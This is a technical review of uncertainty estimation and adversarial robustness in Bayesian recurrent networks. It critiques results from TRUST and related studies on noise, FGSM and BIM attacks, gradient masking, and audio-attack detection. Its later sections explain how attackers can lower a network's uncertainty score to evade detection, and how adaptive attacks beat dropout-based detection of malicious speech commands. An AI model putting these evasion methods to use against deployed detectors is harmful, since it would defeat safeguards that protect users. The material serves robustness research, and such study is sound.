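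For each dataset, all the networks had the same number of layers and units. Dera and colleagues tuned the learning rate, number of epochs and KL weight separately for each network. They trained the networks on clean data and added Gaussian noise only to the test inputs. The low, medium and high noise levels had standard deviations of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, except on ECG5000, where they were 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

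They compared pairs of networks with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which takes paired measurements, ranks the differences by size and checks whether one sign outweighs the other. The test detects consistent differences even when they are very small. On the weather data at high noise, for example, TRUST's error of 0.063 differs from DeepAR's 0.064 at the 99% level, though the difference is too small to matter in forecasting. The results tables also give a single figure for each network and noise level, with no spread across repeated training runs.

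### Accuracy under Gaussian noise

The forecasting results, as root mean square errors (lower is better), are as follows.

| Network | Weather, clean | Weather, high noise | Power, clean | Power, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST LSTM | 0.024 | 0.063 | 0.508 | 0.802 |
| Bayes by Backprop LSTM | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.511 | 1.172 |
| Variational dropout LSTM | 0.034 | 0.066 | 0.500 | 1.012 |
| DeepAR | 0.032 | 0.064 | 0.544 | 0.867 |
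| Standard LSTM | 0.025 | 0.067 | 0.496 | 1.200 |
| TRUST GRU | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.508 | 0.862 |
| Bayes by Backprop GRU | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.519 | 1.211 |
| Variational dropout GRU | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.497 | 0.968 |
| Standard GRU | 0.039 | 0.105 | 0.495 | 1.386 |

On the weather data, the five LSTMs end up with almost the same error, and the GRU with variational dropout is the best GRU at high noise. The standard GRU does much worse, but its error was already 56% above the standard LSTM's on clean data, so it may have trained badly. TRUST has a real advantage on the power consumption data, where its LSTM's error grows by 58% from clean data to high noise, compared with 142% for the standard LSTM. The TRUST GRU leads only at high noise. Variational dropout is slightly better at low noise (0.542 against 0.566) and medium noise (0.651 against 0.653).

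Bayes by Backprop, which also learns a weight posterior, does barely better than standard training on the power data (1.172 against 1.200). DeepAR has no weight posterior, yet it ranks second to TRUST among the LSTMs on both datasets at high noise. Its error on the power data grows by 59%, about as much as TRUST's.

TRUST and DeepAR both train with a Gaussian likelihood that fits the predicted variance to the size of the errors. Wiessner, Bezirganyan and colleagues (2024) use a loss of this form in *Uncertainty-Aware Time Series Anomaly Detection* and argue that it makes training less sensitive to noise, because a residual counts for less where the predicted variance is large. This could explain part of TRUST's advantage. Training an ordinary LSTM with deterministic weights on the same loss would test this. DeepAR is close to such a model, but it also has a separate encoder and decoder.

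The classification results point the same way. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Traffic, clean | Traffic, medium | Traffic, high | ECG, clean | ECG, medium | ECG, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST LSTM | 87.1 | 84.1 | 64.1 | 93.2 | 82.0 | 73.0 |
| Bayes by Backprop LSTM | 87.2 | 74.5 | 42.9 | 92.4 | 80.7 | 68.9 |
| Variational dropout LSTM | 87.1 | 79.5 | 59.3 | 95.2 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
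| Standard LSTM | 86.8 | 80.0 | 60.0 | 95.2 | 79.4 | 65.2 |
| TRUST GRU | 88.7 | 76.5 | 52.4 | 93.8 | 87.2 | 76.4 |
| Bayes by Backprop GRU | 86.5 | 45.6 | 19.6 | 92.6 | 82.2 | 67.7 |
| Variational dropout GRU | 88.8 | 76.2 | 52.3 | 93.2 | 85.6 | 73.4 |
| Standard GRU | 88.8 | 71.2 | 47.0 | 96.2 | 78.6 | 64.8 |

On the traffic data, Bayes by Backprop performs 17 points worse than standard training in the LSTM and 27 points worse in the GRU. One possible cause is that the training data leave some weights undetermined, a weakness that Izmailov and colleagues found in image networks, but nobody has checked this for the traffic networks. Variational dropout performs about as well as standard training in the LSTM and five points better in the GRU.

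TRUST's lead over standard training on the traffic data is modest, and at high noise it is not statistically significant for either the LSTM or the GRU. The percentages are consistent with a test set of about 170 sequences, in which the gap between 64.1% and 60.0% would be seven sequences. The evidence is stronger on ECG5000, where TRUST beats standard training at high noise by 8 points in the LSTM and 12 in the GRU, both statistically significant. But at low noise, the TRUST GRU has the lowest accuracy of the four (90.6%, against 93.3% to 93.6% for the others).

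The benefit therefore comes from TRUST specifically, and only on some datasets. A weight posterior alone is not enough to produce it, since the results of Bayes by Backprop range from slightly better than standard training to much worse.

### Dropout in a liquid network

In *A Novel Uncertainty-Aware Liquid Neural Network for Noise-Resilient Time Series Forecasting*, Akpinar, Atila and colleagues (2025) test dropout on a liquid neural network, a recurrent network whose hidden state follows a differential equation driven by the input. They apply dropout at a rate of 10% to the recurrent weight matrix, keep it on at test time, and run 20 forward passes for each prediction.

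They forecast a simulated signal at three noise levels, given as peak signal-to-noise ratios (PSNR). The PSNR compares the noise with the signal's peak instead of its average power, so it is higher than the SNR (by 3 dB for a sine wave). They measure accuracy by R², the share of the variance in the targets that the forecast explains.

| PSNR | R² with dropout | R² without dropout | Reduction in unexplained variance |
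|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 0.940 | 0.877 | 52% |
| 10 dB | 0.817 | 0.759 | 24% |
| 5 dB | 0.601 | 0.589 | 3% |

In Akpinar and colleagues' figures, the dropout network's performance drops more than the standard network's as noise increases. Between 20 and 5 dB, R² falls by 0.34 with dropout and by 0.29 without it, and the dropout network's lead almost disappears. They nevertheless conclude that the dropout network maintains its advantage and that the standard network's performance drops more.

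Dropout may not be to blame for the shrinking lead, though. The target is the next value of the signal, and if that value is also noisy, no forecast can explain all of its variance. For a sine wave, the highest possible R² would be 0.98 at 20 dB, 0.83 at 10 dB and 0.61 at 5 dB. If the simulated signal behaves similarly, both networks are close to the limit at 5 dB, so their scores can't differ much.

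Some of the dropout network's lead at 20 dB may come from faster training. In a separate run on a signal with a little noise, it led by 0.064 after 100 epochs (0.885 against 0.821) but by only 0.011 after 1,000 (0.914 against 0.903).

Akpinar and colleagues also added noise to six classification datasets. The dropout network's accuracy fell from 97.8% at 25 dB to 90.4% at 5 dB on a set of wine analyses, and from 82.8% to 74.4% on heart arrhythmias. They don't report the standard network's accuracy with noise on these datasets, so there is no way to tell from these figures whether dropout helped.

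### When TRUST's variance rises

To study uncertainty, Dera and colleagues raised the noise step by step and averaged the predictive variance over all test examples at each level. They subtracted the clean-data average from each of these averages and marked the SNR at which the increase became significant at the 95% level. The table shows this SNR for TRUST under Gaussian noise and how far its performance had declined by that point.

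| Dataset and network | SNR at or below which the variance is significantly higher | Error or accuracy, clean | Error or accuracy at that SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, LSTM | 8 dB | 0.024 | 0.063 |
| Weather, GRU | 8 dB | 0.028 | 0.063 |
| Power, LSTM | 18 dB | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Power, GRU | 30 dB | 0.5 | 0.51 |
| Traffic, LSTM | −8 dB | 87% | 64% |
| ECG5000, LSTM | 8 dB | 93% | 90% |

On the power consumption and ECG5000 data, the warning comes while the network is still nearly as accurate as on clean data. On the weather data, it comes when the error has more than doubled, and on the traffic data, when the LSTM already misclassifies more than a third of the sequences.

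The errors at these points can also be used to convert the named noise levels to decibels. On the weather data, high noise corresponds to 8 dB. Halving the noise adds 6 dB, so medium noise is about 14 dB and low noise about 20 dB. Medium noise already raised the LSTM's error by half, to 0.036, without a significant rise in variance. On the traffic data, high noise corresponds to −8 dB and low noise to about 4 dB. "Low" noise on the traffic data is therefore stronger, relative to the signal, than "high" noise on the weather data, so comparisons between datasets should use the SNR.

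The significance test checks only that the variance has increased, so a network could pass it and still be badly overconfident. To keep matching the squared error on the weather data, the variance would have to grow by a factor of $(0.063/0.024)^2$, or about 6.9, between clean inputs and inputs at an SNR of 8 dB. The first layer's weights alone would increase it by only 16% at that SNR. On the power consumption data at 18 dB, the variance would have to grow by about 16%, and the first layer's weights alone would increase it by 1.6%.

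The variance of Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout also rose significantly on the power consumption dataset, though this took stronger noise than for TRUST. It did not rise significantly on the other three datasets. Sampling error probably doesn't explain this, because although each variance comes from only 20 draws, averaging over 1,000 inputs reduces the error to about 1% if the draws are independent.

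The curves are hard to compare by eye because the sampled variances may be much smaller than TRUST's variance, which covers the whole error. After the clean variance is subtracted, an increase of 0.001 looks the same whether the clean variance was 0.001 or 0.1, although it doubles the first and raises the second by only 1%. A large relative increase in a small variance can therefore look flat next to TRUST's curve. TRUST also does better on the significance test, which does not have this problem.

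The two classification tasks lack a useful baseline, the highest class probability from a standard classifier. That probability often falls when the input is noisy, and it requires no extra computation. The variance of a class probability also depends on how extreme the probability is, so part of the rise in TRUST's variance may reflect the same fall. The curves cover only the Bayesian networks, so they don't show whether TRUST's variance is a better warning than an ordinary class probability.

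### Whether the training data contained noise

All of these networks learned from clean data, but Wiessner and colleagues varied the noise in both the training and test data. Their network is an LSTM autoencoder, which compresses a short window of a time series and then reconstructs it. They estimate epistemic variance from 100 dropout masks and aleatoric variance from an output trained to predict it. They apply dropout only between layers, at a rate of 30%, so the recurrent weights stay fixed across masks.

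The data were sine waves of amplitude 1 with a period of 100 points. Wiessner and colleagues made five versions, with noise of 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% and 50% of the amplitude. They trained a network on each version and tested every network at all five noise levels. They repeated this with two network sizes and with windows of 10 and 25 points.

In general, the median of both uncertainties rose with the noise in the test data. But it hardly changed for networks trained on little or no noise, even when the test data were very noisy. Networks trained on more noise gave higher estimates, though some no longer distinguished between noise levels, which Wiessner and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting. Network size made little difference.

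This agrees with the flat curves for variational dropout in the TRUST study, where the training data had no added noise either. It also suggests training on data with varied amounts of noise as a remedy. But this requires knowing roughly what disturbances to expect, and the estimates may still be poor for other kinds.

In a second experiment, Wiessner and colleagues trained on nearly clean waves and inserted one anomaly into each test series. Doubling the amplitude for two periods generally raised both uncertainties, and halving it lowered them. The formulas for weight uncertainty predict this dependence on the input's magnitude. It could be dangerous in practice, because a heart monitor of this kind may report less uncertainty when an electrode works loose and the signal fades to half its strength.

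The uncertainty also responded less when the windows were longer. A single extreme value produced a clear peak in the uncertainty with windows of 10 points, a faint disturbance with 25 and mostly no change with longer ones. With windows of 100 points, the aleatoric variance did not respond even to the change in amplitude. Wiessner and colleagues again suggest overfitting as an explanation, since they checked the validation loss only every tenth epoch.

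### Moving digits on an unfamiliar path

Inputs can also differ from the training data in ways other than noise. Hwang and colleagues tested their moment-propagating GRU on short videos of a handwritten digit moving across a 64-by-64-pixel frame. The network receives ten frames and predicts the next ten. For comparison, they trained an LSTM with dropout and the same number of parameters until the two models had similar test errors.

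During training, the digit always moved in a straight line at an angle of 20 degrees and covered 5% of the frame's width per step. Hwang and colleagues then made sets of 100 test films that departed from this in one respect:

- the angle was 25, 30 or 35 degrees;
- the speed was 5.5%, 6% or 6.5% of the frame's width per step;
- each pixel received random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6.

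The films predicted for a new angle or speed showed a well-formed digit moving smoothly, but the digit did not follow the true path. A viewer who saw only the prediction would have had no reason to doubt it. In both networks, the variance, summed over the pixels of each frame and averaged over time and test films, rose with each departure from the training conditions.

The rise in uncertainty under pixel noise is weaker evidence than it seems. Noise between 0 and 0.6 averages 0.3, so it brightens the whole frame as well as making it grainy. Over 4,096 pixels, it adds roughly 490 to the sum of the squared pixel values, compared with about 90 from a typical digit. In a network that propagates moments, an input that much larger automatically raises the first-layer variance.

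The changes in angle and speed don't have this problem, because the digit and the background are as bright as before. The extra variance must come from the pattern of movement, so these tests are better evidence that variance in a recurrent network can respond to unfamiliarity itself. They are an easy case, though, since the networks had seen only one path.

Hwang and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the variance between the GRU and the dropout LSTM, because a larger variance for the same unfamiliar film does not mean that a network's uncertainty is better. The useful comparison is between familiar and unfamiliar inputs within one network. Maps of the variance across the frame looked similar for both networks, so on this task the sampling-free GRU gave much the same indication of uncertainty in a fraction of the computing time.

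They also trained the GRU on films with two digits and tested it on films with three. Its predictions were generally poor, as it tended to reduce the scene to two digits, and the variance was extremely high for many pixels. This held even when the three digits barely overlapped and were easy to see.

### English in reverse

To test unfamiliar language input, Fortunato and colleagues reversed the word order of the Penn Treebank test set, which has about 80,000 words, and gave both versions to their trained networks. The words in the reversed text are still familiar, but their order no longer resembles English, so a network should be much less certain about the next word.

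They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the predicted distribution over the vocabulary,

$$H = -\sum_{w} p(w)\,\log p(w),$$

averaged over all positions in the text. If $k$ words are equally likely and all others impossible, the entropy is $\ln k$ nats. Subtracting the average for ordinary text from the average for reversed text gives the entropy gap.

| Network | Entropy gap (nats per word) |
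|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop, 10 weight draws | about 0.67 |
| Bayes by Backprop, mean weights | just under 0.65 |
| Dropout switched off at test time | below 0.62 |
| Dropout, sampled masks | below 0.58 |

Bayes by Backprop has the larger entropy gap between reversed and ordinary text, but about 97% of that gap remains when every weight is fixed at its mean. This part comes from the ordinary output probabilities of a single network, since fixed weights leave no disagreement between draws. Training with random weights seems to have improved those probabilities, while averaging over the posterior added only about 0.02 nats to the gap. In the dropout network, sampling made the gap smaller. It must have raised the entropy on ordinary text by about 0.04 nats more than on reversed text, whereas a warning signal should rise more on reversed text.

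The gap is also small given how strange the input is. With mean weights, the entropy on reversed text was 4.48 nats, equivalent to choosing among 88 equally likely words. A forecast that ignores context and uses only how often each word occurs in the test set has an entropy of 6.33 nats, or 561 words. Reversing a text doesn't change its word counts, so this forecast's uncertainty would be exactly right for reversed text. An entropy of 4.48 nats would be justified only if the network could predict reversed English far better than word frequencies can, which seems unlikely for a network trained on normal word order.

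Fortunato and colleagues expect a better-calibrated network to have a larger gap, but overconfidence on ordinary text also widens it. Their figures suggest that some of the gap comes from this overconfidence. Subtracting the gap from 4.48 gives an entropy of about 3.83 nats on ordinary text. The same kind of network had a test perplexity of 75.5, which is a loss of $\ln 75.5 = 4.32$ nats per word. In a well-calibrated network, the entropy and the loss would be about equal. If both figures come from the same trained network, it was overconfident by roughly half a nat per word on ordinary text.

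### Averages and single predictions

All of these experiments report uncertainty as an average over many inputs, except those of Wiessner and colleagues, who used medians. A doctor reading one heartbeat trace has only one variance, so an increase in the average may help little.

Suppose the predictive variances for clean traces are roughly normally distributed, with a mean of 0.030 and a standard deviation of 0.010, because some heartbeats are harder to classify than others. Suppose also that noise raises each variance by 0.002. In a paired test over 1,000 traces, this increase is overwhelmingly significant because all the differences have the same sign. But a randomly chosen noisy trace has a higher variance than a clean trace from a different patient only 56% of the time. An alarm that flags 5% of clean traces would flag about 7% of noisy ones.

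The average can also rise because of a few inputs. If noise multiplies the variance by ten for one trace in twenty and leaves the rest unchanged, the average goes up by 45%, even though the variance can't be used to detect the noise in 95% of the traces. The median would hardly move in this case, but it would rise if the variance increased slightly for every trace, so reporting both would help to distinguish the two patterns.

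The variance is almost useless for a single trace, but averaging it over successive readings can reveal a sensor's gradual deterioration over a day. In the example with an increase of 0.002, the average of 100 readings has a standard error of 0.001 if the readings are independent. The increase is then two standard errors, which is enough to justify checking the sensor.

To test whether the variance shows which predictions are wrong, one has to compare it with the errors at a fixed noise level. TRUST's LSTM classifies 64% of the noisy traffic sequences correctly, so one could set aside the 36% with the highest variance and count the errors among the rest. If the variance identified the errors perfectly, all the remaining predictions would be correct, and if it were unrelated to them, about 64% would be. The average variance could rise by the same amount in either case.

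## Adversarial attacks on Bayesian recurrent networks

Dera and colleagues also used FGSM and BIM to attack the networks from their noise experiments. They used only untargeted attacks on the forecasting networks, but both targeted and untargeted attacks on the classifiers. The target was always class 3. The largest change allowed to any input element, $\epsilon$, went up to 0.2 for forecasts, 0.07 for heartbeats (ECG5000) and 0.005 for road traffic (PeMS-SF).

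### Heartbeats and road traffic

The table gives accuracy in per cent under FGSM with the largest $\epsilon$.

| Network | ECG, targeted | ECG, untargeted | Traffic, targeted | Traffic, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST LSTM | 84.2 | 2.4 | 43.5 | 31.2 |
| Bayes by Backprop LSTM | 4.2 | 2.2 | 18.1 | 10.1 |
| Variational dropout LSTM | 8.8 | 1.4 | 29.4 | 19.4 |
| Standard LSTM | 2.6 | 1.0 | 12.9 | 10.6 |
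| TRUST GRU | 85.9 | 40.0 | 33.5 | 7.6 |
| Bayes by Backprop GRU | 8.6 | 3.7 | 11.9 | 5.2 |
| Variational dropout GRU | 16.2 | 3.8 | 14.7 | 7.0 |
| Standard GRU | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

The study's most striking result, the gap between 84.2% and 2.6% on ECG5000, comes from a targeted attack towards class 3. An untargeted attack of the same size leaves the TRUST LSTM that scored 84.2% with only 2.4%, hardly better than the others. A network is robust at a given $\epsilon$ only if no change of that size makes it err, so this network's robust accuracy can't be higher than 2.4%. The 84.2% shows only that the targeted attack seldom succeeded. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that targeted attacks are harder for an attacker, and that robustness to untargeted attacks is harder for a defender to show.

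Under untargeted attack, TRUST keeps a clear lead with the GRU on ECG5000 and with the LSTM on the traffic data, but not with the LSTM on ECG5000 or the GRU on the traffic data. The variance formulas do not predict this pattern. On the traffic data, the TRUST LSTM leads the LSTM with standard training by about 35 of 170 sequences.

The untargeted attack also missed many errors it could have caused. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the standard LSTM's accuracy was 40.2% under untargeted FGSM but only 8.0% under targeted FGSM. Any change that makes the model misclassify a heartbeat as a chosen class would also succeed as an untargeted attack, so the best untargeted attack lowers accuracy at least as much as any targeted one. All four LSTMs scored between 40% and 42% in the untargeted test, so they look equally robust, but the attack may have been too weak to separate them.

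### Weather and power consumption

For the forecasting LSTMs, the root mean square errors were as follows.

| Network | Weather, FGSM 0.05 | Weather, FGSM 0.1 | Weather, FGSM 0.2 | Power, FGSM 0.2 | Power, BIM 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 1.353 | 1.319 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.102 | 0.179 | 0.302 | 1.973 | 1.998 |
| Variational dropout | 0.091 | 0.146 | 0.243 | 1.666 | 1.663 |
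| DeepAR | 0.058 | 0.105 | 0.217 | 1.589 | 1.547 |
| Standard | 0.083 | 0.142 | 0.248 | 1.993 | 2.054 |

TRUST does best at $\epsilon = 0.2$, and its lead is larger than under random noise. On the weather data its error is 20% below the standard LSTM's, compared with 6% under Gaussian noise of the same size. Bayes by Backprop does worse than standard training on the weather data. DeepAR, whose weights are fixed, matches TRUST at the two smaller values of $\epsilon$. As with random noise, only the two networks whose loss fits a variance to the errors do well.

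TRUST's errors on the weather data are close to $\epsilon$, and a forecaster that follows the level of the series can hardly do better. If an attacker raises every recent reading by 0.2, such a forecaster's predictions also rise by about 0.2, assuming that readings and forecasts are on the same scale. The standard LSTM's errors exceed this limit by about a quarter.

Among the GRUs, TRUST also has the lowest error at $\epsilon = 0.2$, with 0.197 on the weather data against 0.387 for standard training. On the power data, variational dropout has a lower error than TRUST at $\epsilon = 0.05$ (0.812 against 0.877) and a slightly lower error at 0.1.

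### When the variance rises under attack

Dera and colleagues repeated their variance test using adversarial attacks instead of noise. The table shows the SNR at or below which TRUST's average variance was significantly higher than it was on clean data.

| Dataset and network | Attack | SNR | Error or accuracy, clean | Error or accuracy at that SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather, LSTM | FGSM and BIM | 8 dB | 0.024 | 0.2 |
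| Weather, GRU | FGSM and BIM | 14 dB | 0.028 | 0.11 |
| Power, LSTM | FGSM and BIM | 36 dB | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Power, GRU | FGSM | 16 dB | 0.5 | 0.88 |
| Power, GRU | BIM | 30 dB | 0.5 | 0.56 |
| Traffic, LSTM | Both, targeted | 23 dB | 87% | 43% |
| Traffic, LSTM | Both, untargeted | 23 dB | 87% | 31% |
| ECG5000, LSTM | Both, targeted | 22 dB | 93% | 84% |
| ECG5000, LSTM | Both, untargeted | 36 dB | 93% | 84% |

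Variance gives the most useful warning when the ECG5000 LSTM is under untargeted attack. It rises while the model still classifies 84% of heartbeats correctly, well before stronger attacks reduce accuracy to 2.4%. On the weather data, the LSTM's error has already grown eightfold by the time the variance is significantly higher, and on the traffic data most answers are wrong by then.

The variances of Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout did not rise significantly under attack, even on the power data, where they had risen under random noise. DeepAR's variance rose on the weather data, but only at 4 dB or below.

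A significant rise at 36 dB needs explaining. The disturbance then has about 1/4,000 of the signal's power, so the larger input alone would raise the first-layer variance by only 0.025%. The attack must be moving the hidden states to where the propagated variance is larger. It may even be aiming for this, because the loss that the attack tries to increase contains the variance. For one forecast with residual $r$ and predicted standard deviation $s$, the fit term of TRUST's loss is $\log s^2 + r^2/s^2$ (up to a constant factor). With $z = r/s$, its gradient with respect to the input is

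$$\frac{2}{s}\Big[(1-z^2)\,\nabla_x s + z\,\nabla_x r\Big].$$

If a forecast was nearly right, with $z = 0.1$, the gradient gives a weight of 0.99 to raising the standard deviation and 0.1 to raising the error. FGSM would then tend to raise the standard deviation, which is the signal that is supposed to detect the attack. At $z = 3$ the weights are −8 and 3, so the attack pushes the standard deviation down, which leaves less of its budget for raising the error. In both cases, FGSM is not the strongest attack on the forecast. How much this matters depends on how strongly $s$ responds to the input. The effect can't be automatic, since DeepAR has a similar loss and its variance hardly reacted. Repeating the attack with the squared error alone would show how much of TRUST's result depends on the choice of loss.

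The two thresholds for the power GRU are also puzzling. FGSM and BIM raised its error by about the same amount at each $\epsilon$, but the SNRs at which its variance became significant differ by 14 dB.

### Steps that are too long

An iterative attack should lower accuracy more than a single-step attack, often by a wide margin. In *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024), a standard classifier of handwritten digits kept 37% accuracy under FGSM but 1% under 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack of the same family as BIM. In the TRUST study, by contrast, the classification accuracies under FGSM and BIM never differ by more than two percentage points.

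The published settings suggest why. Dera and colleagues ran BIM for up to 100 iterations with a step size $\alpha$ of 1, while $\epsilon$ was at most 0.2. Every step therefore carries each input element far outside the allowed region, and the clipping brings it back to the edge. As long as no gradient element is exactly zero, the update reduces to

$$x'_{k+1} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x'_k)\big),$$

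apart from a further limit that keeps the inputs between 0 and 1. The first iteration is exactly FGSM. Later ones can only flip elements from one extreme to the other, and if the gradient has the same signs at the new point, nothing changes at all.

An example with a single input element shows how FGSM and BIM can fail. Let $\delta$ be the change to the element, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, and let the loss be $1 - 3|\delta - 0.06|$, which peaks at $\delta = 0.06$. The loss starts at 0.82. FGSM moves to $\delta = 0.2$, where the loss is 0.58. BIM with a step size of 1 also moves to 0.2, but the gradient there has the opposite sign, so it next moves to −0.2 and then alternates between the two. After 100 iterations it is at −0.2 with a loss of 0.22, which is lower than the loss from FGSM or from leaving the input unchanged. With steps of 0.02, BIM would reach the peak after three iterations.

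This could also account for the results on the power data, where BIM was slightly weaker than FGSM against TRUST (1.319 for BIM and 1.353 for FGSM in the LSTM, 1.306 and 1.368 in the GRU) but slightly stronger against Bayes by Backprop and standard training. If the loss surface of TRUST is more curved within the allowed region, long steps would overshoot more often, and TRUST would look more robust than it is. The attacks used the same nominal step size on all the networks, but it may have been less suitable for some than for others.

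### Masked gradients

Gradient attacks can fail on a vulnerable network if its gradients give them no useful direction, an effect called gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on it. With attacks designed for each defence, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" describes three ways a defence can deprive an attacker of useful gradients. Some defences contain operations with no usable derivative, or suffer from numerical errors. Others are random at test time, so a gradient from one draw is unreliable. Others involve a very long chain of computation, in which gradients vanish or explode. A recurrent network has such a chain whenever it processes a long sequence. If an LSTM's forget gate stays at 0.9, the influence of an early input through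 the cell shrinks to about 0.00003 of its size over 100 steps. FGSM can still use very small gradients because it needs only their sign, but it leaves an input element unchanged if the computed gradient for that element rounds to zero.

A classifier's gradients can also vanish at the output, because in 32-bit arithmetic the leading class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its score is about 18 above the rest. Feng and colleagues found that large scores had caused zero gradients in earlier work on Bayesian networks. In all the implementations they examined, the attack also applied the softmax twice, because the network already returned probabilities and the loss function converted them again.

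Masking often leaves traces. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- single-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- attacks without access to the gradients do better than attacks with it;
- an attack with no limit on its size still fails on some inputs;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed;
- a larger $\epsilon$ doesn't make the attack more successful.

The power results fit the first description, though the long steps may explain them. The traffic LSTM's results fit the last description. When $\epsilon$ rose from 0.003 to 0.005, its accuracy under untargeted FGSM fell from 31.8% to 31.2%, a difference of one sequence in 170, while the standard LSTM's fell from 19.4% to 10.6%. Dera and colleagues do not report unbounded or gradient-free attacks.

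These signs cast doubt on TRUST's robustness but do not disprove it. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five signs do not cover every case of masking, so the absence of all five would not prove robustness either.

A better test would be easy, because TRUST makes the same predictions as an ordinary network that uses TRUST's mean weights. An attacker can therefore discard the variances and attack the ordinary network with small steps and either squared error or cross-entropy (the usual classification loss). Any adversarial example that works on the ordinary network must also work on TRUST. Feng and colleagues recommend a similar check for Bayesian networks that seem to resist attack. If TRUST still kept 40.0% on ECG5000 under such an attack, the case for its robustness would be much stronger.

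A gradient-free attack would be another check. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Attacks for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) proposes such attacks because vanishing gradients make gradient-based attacks on Bayesian networks unreliable.

### Attacking the average and the warning

If a network draws random weights at test time, an attack computed from one draw may exploit a weakness that the next draw lacks. The attacker should therefore average gradients over several draws, as Athalye and colleagues do at every step of their attacks on randomised defences.

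Feng and colleagues recommend attacking the loss of the averaged prediction rather than the average of the individual losses. Suppose three weight draws give the true class probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01. Their average is 0.60, so the network is still right, and an attack has to change the first two draws. If the class scores of all three draws are equally sensitive to the input, the third draw, which is already wrong, supplies 83% of the total gradient strength for the average loss but only 5% for the loss of the averaged prediction.

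Dera and colleagues do not say how many random draws they used to compute the attack gradients for Bayes by Backprop and variational dropout. If they used only one, the attacks were probably weaker than they could have been, and these two methods are less robust than the tables suggest. This can't explain TRUST's lead, because TRUST has no randomness at test time and stronger attacks on the other two methods would widen the gap.

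A thorough evaluation must also attack the uncertainty score, because an attacker who knows that high variance triggers an alarm will try to keep the variance low. Feng and colleagues built an attack called PGD+ that does this. Its first 40 steps try to make the output wrong, and the next 40, which don't require the true answer, try to lower the network's uncertainty. Both stages stay within the same $\epsilon$ of the original input and use ten weight draws per step.

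TRUST's variance is easy to attack in this way because it is a differentiable function of the input. An attacker can start from an input that already fools the network and follow the gradient of $\Sigma_{\hat y}$ downwards. None of the attacks in the TRUST study aimed to lower the variance. The rises in variance are therefore evidence that it can help detect attackers who don't know about it, but they give little indication of what would happen with an attacker who does.

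### Speech recognisers under attack

A limited search found no independent replication of the TRUST attack results, but it did find one attack study on a recurrent network with dropout uncertainty. *Detecting Audio Attacks on ASR Systems with Dropout Uncertainty* (Jayashankar, Le Roux and Moulin, 2020) studied attacks on DeepSpeech, a speech recogniser built on a bidirectional recurrent network, which reads the recording forwards and backwards. The attacks changed short recordings so that DeepSpeech transcribed them as "okay google unlock phone and delete files".

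One method of detecting an attack transcribes a recording 50 times with random dropout masks and counts the single-character edits between each transcript and the most central one. Clean speech tends to give similar transcripts, while the attacker's sentence tends to be transcribed with different errors each time. At a dropout rate of 10%, a threshold on the spread of these edit counts correctly classified 96.5% of recordings as clean or attacked.

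Jayashankar and colleagues then tested an attacker who knows about the defence. This attack searches for a change to the input that produces the malicious sentence both with and without dropout, which makes the transcripts agree more. Detection accuracy fell to 81.0%, even though they had trained the detector on this kind of attack. The attack used a dropout rate of 5% and seldom produced the intended sentence at higher rates. The result is encouraging for using dropout to warn of attacks, but the attack applied dropout to every layer except the LSTM layers, so it did not test uncertainty in the recurrent weights.

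In *Detecting Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition via Uncertainty Quantification*, Däubener, Schönherr and colleagues (2020) compared several measures of uncertainty on a spoken-digit recogniser. Their networks are feedforward rather than recurrent, and supply probabilities to a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for sequences. They attacked a standard network, a Bayesian network, a network with dropout and an ensemble of five networks, using PGD to try to make the recogniser output a chosen sequence of digits.

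The next table shows how well two of the measures separated 1,000 attacked recordings from 1,000 clean ones at $\epsilon = 0.05$. The score is the probability that a random attacked recording has higher uncertainty than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance level.

| Network | Entropy | Variance between draws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.989 | – |
| Bayesian | 0.988 | 0.667 |
| Dropout | 0.978 | 0.637 |
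| Ensemble | 0.990 | 0.455 |

Entropy, which needs only one set of output probabilities, detected attacks almost perfectly, and it worked as well in the standard network as in the others. The variance between draws was a poor detector. In the Bayesian network, its score fell to 0.489 when the attack was weaker ($\epsilon = 0.02$), while entropy scored 0.998. This resembles the flat variance of the sampling methods in the TRUST study. But the attacks were not designed to lower the entropy, so its high scores were measured only against an attacker who ignores the detector.

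The three networks with uncertainty estimates were harder to steer towards the chosen digits than the standard network. But all four lost the original digits equally, so the uncertainty estimates again gave protection against the targeted goal, not against the loss of accuracy. Averaging the attack gradient over several draws weakened these attacks, contrary to the usual advice, so Däubener and colleagues used a single draw. They suspect that the hidden Markov model caused this weakening, because it favours outputs that are consistent over time.

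More recent work on recurrent models uses stronger attacks. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026) tested LSTM and GRU classifiers of network traffic with FGSM and then with PGD, but these were ordinary intrusion detectors without posteriors over their weights.

Certification avoids the problem of weak attacks because it proves that no change up to a given size can alter the answer. Certification methods exist for recurrent networks with fixed weights, but the same limited search found none that covers a distribution over the weights. This may not matter for TRUST's predictions, since a bound for the LSTM with mean weights would apply to them directly. TRUST's variance would need a separate bound, as would the averaged predictions of the sampling methods.

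## Attacks on Bayesian networks of other kinds

Most of the evidence about attacks on Bayesian networks comes from feedforward image classifiers, but much of it also applies to recurrent networks. For any fixed weights, an unrolled LSTM is a differentiable function of the whole input sequence, just as an image classifier is of the pixels. Gradient attacks therefore work in the same way on both and fail for the same reasons.

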